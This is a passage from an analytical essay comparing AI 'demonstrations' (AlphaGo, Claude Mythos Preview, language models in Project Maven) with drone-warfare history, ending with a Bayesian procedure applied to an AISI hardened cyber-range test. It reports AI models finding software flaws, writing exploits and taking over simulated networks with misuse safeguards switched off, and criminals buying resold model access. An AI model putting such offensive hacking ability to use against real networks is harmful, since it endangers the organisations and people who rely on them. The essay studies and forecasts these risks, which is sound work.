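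The professors' account is decent evidence that the match changed opinions, but weaker evidence that it caused the plan, because the State Council had already named AI as a priority in its "Internet Plus" policy of July 2015, eight months before Lee Sedol's defeat. Chinese ministries issued a three-year AI programme in May 2016, so soon after the match that officials had probably begun drafting it earlier. In October 2016 the White House published an AI research strategy, which gave Chinese planners another reason to act.

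China would therefore probably have had a national AI plan without AlphaGo, much as the US Marines would have bought loitering munitions without Karabakh. The match may have brought the plan forward or made it more ambitious. The plan set a target of 1 trillion yuan for the core AI industry by 2030, but nobody can say how much of the money that followed was due to the match.

The match was also poor evidence about military power. Horowitz uses AlphaGo as his example of narrow AI, a program that does one task and has no prospect of doing another. The match did not show whether AlphaGo's methods would work on a battlefield, where the rules are unclear and the enemy hides, though a general could reasonably have taken it as a sign that those methods were improving quickly.

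### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model, which is software trained on huge amounts of text that can converse, write programs and operate a computer. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of flaws in other people's software, including flaws in every major operating system and web browser. According to *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, the company gave access only to a few major technology firms, which could then repair their products before attackers had anything similar.

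Opinion changed within weeks, then partly changed back. Officials in several countries met with banks to discuss the danger, and by early May the White House was considering rules for the release of new models. On 20 May, Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported that cybersecurity workers had been calmer throughout, and that some of them thought the wider reaction was overblown.

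The technical evidence justifies some concern, but less than the initial alarm. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the model improved on its predecessors at a time when cyber capabilities were already rising quickly. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network.

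Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a June review by an American research group, separates two skills that an attacker needs, finding a flaw in a program and writing an exploit, the code that takes advantage of the flaw. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit writing, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. The estimate is very uncertain, with a range of three to 13 months, but even three months is a real jump.

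The gain in finding flaws is harder to measure. Epoch AI found that 21 prominent organisations disclosed 142 percent more serious flaws in April than the 2025 level, and 262 percent more in May. But Anthropic was offering up to $100 million in free use of its models at the time, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same effort. The TB2's contribution in western Libya was similarly hard to separate from other factors.

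One case helps separate the effect of the model from the effect of the money spent. The volunteers who maintain curl, a program that moves data across the internet, had reportedly already been checking it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and reported four others that were not real. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview did better than the earlier tools. Curl is among the most carefully checked programs, so this result is weaker evidence about ordinary software, which has more flaws left to find.

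Attacks lagged behind the warnings. In June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform hacking in months rather than years. On 3 November, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that software makers were repairing hundreds of flaws in a single update. Programmers had patched more than a thousand flaws in the core of the Linux operating system in one month. But experts had not seen a corresponding rise in attackers exploiting flaws.

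Three weeks later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. This is less of a contradiction than it appears because, as Martin (2026) explains in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the attackers were using AI on old weaknesses, such as forgotten passwords for software services. They would not have needed a model that is good at finding unknown flaws.

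The agency's account does not connect the rise to Mythos. It describes attackers who combined ready-made hacking software with cheap models that anyone can download, or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. Some of the resold access may have been to Anthropic's models, but the agency named none. One would expect a rise beginning five months after the announcement if the capability had leaked slowly, but also if freely available models had kept improving.

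### Language models in the Maven system

Project Maven began in April 2017 as a Pentagon effort to have software search drone video for people and vehicles. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reviews a history of the project by the journalist Katrina Manson. Special forces in Somalia received the software by the end of 2017, found it useless and disconnected it. The software later helped them sometimes, although more than half of its detections were wrong.

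Maven began in 2017, but most of the US military came to support it only after 2022, when American officers used it to find Russian targets for Ukraine. They passed on about 70 targets on some days and 267 on the busiest. A sceptic who took charge in 2022 of the agency that had absorbed much of Maven became a full supporter of the project within a few years.

For most of this time Maven relied on computer vision, which recognises objects in pictures. In November 2024 Palantir, which builds Maven's main platform, agreed with Anthropic to bring the Claude language model onto classified networks. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, analysts can now ask the system questions in ordinary language, and the model can look for patterns across thousands of detections.

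Steckler gives the most quoted figures, that staff could process fewer than 100 targets a day without AI, 1,000 with computer vision and 5,000 once Claude was added to the system. His source is an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's mapping and imagery agency. CSIS traces the fivefold gain from language models to an anonymous official of the same agency in Manson's book, so the whole claim may rest on one person.

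The figures also count targets that staff could process, not targets that aircraft hit or analysts identified correctly. US forces struck about 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war with Iran, or roughly 340 a day. Even the 1,000 a day that computer vision reportedly allowed was almost three times that average. The extra capacity may have mattered on the first day, when US forces struck more than 1,000 targets, but it can hardly explain the pace of the whole campaign. Manson herself cautions in Tech Policy Press' *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* that the early rate of strikes need not be due to AI.

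There is better evidence that Maven saves labour. In Army exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 staff. Claude almost certainly did not contribute to that gain, because it reached the classified networks later.

Spending on Maven is easier to track than its effect, though its full budget is secret. The Pentagon raised the ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract above $1 billion in May 2025, long before the war with Iran. In March 2026, early in the war, the deputy defence secretary ordered that Maven become a permanent programme. The Pentagon's request for 2027 includes $2.3 billion for the platform and a related network, though Congress may grant less. Palantir claims that the number of Maven users has doubled every six months, and CSIS infers from this that there are about 80,000.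 Like Baykar's customer totals, that estimate relies on the seller's own claims.

| Demonstration | Opinion | Money | Use | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, March 2016 | Chinese officials alarmed, by their advisers' account | National plan 16 months later | None that anyone can trace to the match | Unknown |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Alarm within weeks, public doubts by 20 May | Up to $100 million in free use at launch | Selected companies from April | More flaws disclosed from April; more AI-assisted attacks from September, with no proven link |
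| Language models in Maven, from November 2024 | Wide attention during the Iran war | $2.3 billion request in April 2026, partly for another system | Iran war, 2026 | Reported fivefold rise in targets processed; no clear strategic gain |

### How AI differs from drones

The most important difference between drones and AI models is how easily they can be copied. A typical TB2 buyer waited 12 to 18 months for its aircraft, but a developer that publishes an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, can make it available worldwide in a day. The remaining delay is the time these developers need to match the leading companies. AISI estimates that open models trail by four to seven months in hacking ability, down from six to ten months in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

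On that estimate, open models would have matched Mythos Preview between August and November 2026, about when the NCSC saw attacks increase. But AISI warned that its figures do not predict whether open models can repeat sudden jumps like that of Mythos Preview. The gap between the leading companies was shorter. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Epoch AI compared the two models in early June and judged the April version of Mythos Preview clearly stronger at writing exploits.

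Horowitz argued in 2018 that military AI should spread quickly, and leave the first user with little advantage, if it grows out of commercial software. If it depends on secret military research, or on computing power that only the richest can afford, the leaders should keep their advantage longer. Hacking tools look like the first kind. Maven is a mixture, because its language model is commercial but its data sources, of which there are 179 or more by CSIS's account of one command, belong to the military and its partners.

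AI providers can also control access in a way that drone makers cannot. A government that quarrels with Turkey may lose spare parts for its TB2s, but it keeps the aircraft. A company that runs a model on its own computers can refuse or withdraw access to it. Anthropic, for example, chose who could use Mythos Preview. The closest case in the drone wars is SpaceX's decision to cut off Russian users of Starlink.

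Even the Pentagon has found it hard to replace an AI model. In 2026 Anthropic refused to allow it "any lawful use" of Claude and kept its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, which forces contractors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work, and the president ordered federal agencies to stop using it within six months. Anthropic went to court. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, admitted that he could not easily switch to another model because fitting one into classified networks takes a lot of work.

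Access controls do not stop every attacker. The NCSC found attackers buying resold access, and open models have no provider to refuse them. In June, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued that restricting Mythos no longer mattered much. That claim was probably too strong at the time, given AISI's warning. A restriction that delays attackers by a few months still gives software makers time to repair flaws.

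Factories matter less for AI than for drones. Ukraine needed hundreds of companies to build millions of FPV drones, while one model can run as thousands of copies if its owner has enough chips and electricity. Each use can also cost little. In AISI's hardest hacking test so far, the newer of the two successful models used a median of $168 of computing per run, less than the price of the cheapest FPV drone. Drone pilots need three months of training, whereas ready-made hacking software does much of the work that would otherwise need a skilled attacker.

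Adoption-capacity theory applies to AI with little alteration, because organisations still have to change before they can use it well. Maven's adoption took five years, several contractors and a war. Steckler expects software tools to face the same inertia and integration problems as drones, although they are simpler to build. Criminals will probably adopt AI faster than ministries, since they have no procurement rules and can tolerate frequent failure.

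Countermeasures against AI-assisted attacks also differ from those against drones. A model that finds software flaws helps both the attacker and the company trying to repair them, whereas a missile that shoots down drones helps only the defender. A software maker can send a repair to every customer at once, but customers may take months to install it. The NCSC considers nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it has seen preventable by ordinary good practice. This resembles the advice that armies should hide their vehicles properly. David Chismon, one of the agency's technology chiefs, still expects attackers to benefit more at first, because automated defences are not mature enough to rely on.

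The contest between hiders and finders has a parallel here. Current attack tools make so many attempts that defenders can easily detect them, but the NCSC warns that developers may make later versions stealthier. Judging the danger by today's tools would repeat the mistake of judging all drones by how they did against Armenian radars, or against Russian ones a few years later.

Outsiders can check some claims about AI far better than claims about a war. A tester can put several models through the same test, repeat it and publish the failures, whereas drone footage shows only the hits. But testers need access to the models and need to know which version they have. Epoch AI found that some of the dispute over Mythos Preview arose because people had tested an early version, which was about as good as GPT-5.5, while Anthropic gave its partners a much stronger one. Several of the tests were also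 too easy to show the difference between the two versions.

Maven is much harder to check than hacking tools or drones. For years, journalists have been unable to get its records through freedom-of-information requests. No equivalent of Oryx counts how many of the targets Maven proposed were real.

### The opposite mistake

Observers who learned from Karabakh to distrust spectacular evidence would have been wrong to discount every AI announcement over the past 18 months. In October, Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts by several groups. The general public and superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less. Only the leaders of AI companies were too optimistic, and a reader who took their "six months" to mean six to 18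 months would have done well.

Todd included his own forecasts. When he argued in March 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, many people accused him of believing company hype. He had expected the main methods behind AI's progress to keep working through 2028, and so far they have. But his forecast of AI's abilities at the end of 2026, which assumed that the trend would continue, turned out to be too low.

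Government testers have also underestimated how fast AI is improving. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated that AI's hacking ability was doubling every eight months. AISI had cut that estimate to 4.7 months by February, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded that pace.

These errors should make forecasters expect more from future models, but how much more is uncertain. The forecasts Todd scored cover a single 18-month run of fast progress. Someone who underestimated the general pace would have missed on many questions at once, so dozens of misses are closer to one piece of evidence than to dozens of independent ones.

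Progress in AI is a separate question from its military or criminal use. In spring 2026, Mythos Preview was more skilled than the trend predicted, but the immediate wave of attacks that people feared had not happened. A forecaster can underestimate the technology while expecting its consequences too soon. Gilli and Gilli's 2016 forecast was similarly right about how hard drones are to operate but wrong about how far drone strikes would spread.

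### A procedure for the next demonstration

The drone record suggests four steps for anyone who has just watched an AI system do something impressive:

1. Write down the exact claim that the event bears on, along with a bolder and a more modest version.
2. Estimate how likely the event was if the claim is false, allowing for failures that nobody would have reported.
3. Forecast talk, orders, budgets, deployment and effect separately, each with a date and an observation that would settle it.
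4. Look for the countermeasure, and ask whether the event included it.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, is a good case to try this on. It describes a simulated company network with stronger protections than the institute's earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models started with a connection to the network but no passwords, and had to gain administrative control of the part that held the company's research. Both succeeded in every completed run, without human help. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. In a blog post on the result, the NCSC called the change in offensive ability a "major step change".

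*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists AISI's caveats about the test. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. The computers ran automatic security software, but no staff monitored the network or responded to the intrusion. One important Windows protection was off because it worked badly in the simulation, and the systems lacked the latest patches. A misconfigured router also let the models reach internal machines without first breaking into the outer ones, a step the designers had meant to require.

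The bold claim is that current models can take over a well-protected network while security staff defend it. The modest claim is that they can take over such a network when nobody is watching. The bold claim implies the modest one, as with cheap drones and well-defended armies. This example again uses Bayes' rule, and all its probabilities are invented to show the method.

| What is true of the best current models | Probability before the test | Probability of the result if so | Probability after |
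|---|---|---|---|
| They can take over protected networks that staff are defending | 0.15 | 0.9 | 0.31 |
| They can do it only when nobody is watching | 0.35 | 0.7 | 0.57 |
| They cannot reliably do either | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.12 |

The modest claim is true in the top two rows, so its probability rises from 0.50 to 0.88. The bold claim's probability doubles but stays below 0.50.

The conclusion depends heavily on the 0.1 in the bottom row, the chance that models without the general skill would have succeeded anyway because of some peculiarity of this network, most obviously the router. If the router made the test so easy that the figure should be 0.4, the probability of the modest claim rises only to 0.66. The failure of GPT-5.6 Sol supports a low figure, since that older model faced the same network, but it does not prove that the newer models would have succeeded with the router set up correctly.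 Selection bias is less of a concern here than with war footage, because AISI built the network before it knew the result and published the older model's failures.

The next step is to forecast the responses separately. Some illustrative answers:

| Response | Observation that would settle it | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Talk | By the end of March 2027, another country's cyber agency cites the test in public advice | 0.9 |
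| Orders | By the end of June 2027, a British ministry announces a new contract for AI agents to test its own networks | 0.6 |
| Budgets | In its next budget, the British government gives the NCSC more money and names AI attacks as a reason | 0.4 |
| Deployment | By the end of July 2027, an open-weight model completes the same test | 0.5 |
| Effect | By the end of 2027, the NCSC reports that an AI agent, acting alone, took over a network whose staff had followed its advice | 0.2 |

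Talk is nearly certain because it needs no funding and has already begun. Budget increases get a lower probability than orders because an agency can sign a small contract with money it already has, while an increase has to survive the kind of bargaining that shrank the Pentagon's drone request. The deployment date is counted from December using AISI's estimate that open models trail by four to seven months. Its probability is only 0.5 because AISI doubts that the lag will hold after a sudden jump.

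The figure for effect is low for two reasons. A real attacker has to want to enter that network and then get past its defenders. Investigators then have to establish that no human steered the attack, which may be impossible even when it is true. Because of this second difficulty, the lack of such a report by the end of 2027 would not show that no such attack had happened.

AISI's test of the models included no human defenders, who can disconnect machines, change passwords and call for help when they notice an intruder on the network. The most informative next event would therefore be the same test with a security team on duty. Suppose the models would succeed with a probability of 0.8 if the bold claim is true, 0.1 if only the modest one is, and 0.02 if neither is. A success would then raise the probability of the bold claim from 0.31 to 0.81, and a failure would cut it to 0.09.

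A company doesn't need to wait for that result to install overdue security updates and have someone monitor its network. These measures cost little compared with a break-in, and they already stop most of the attacks the NCSC has seen since September.
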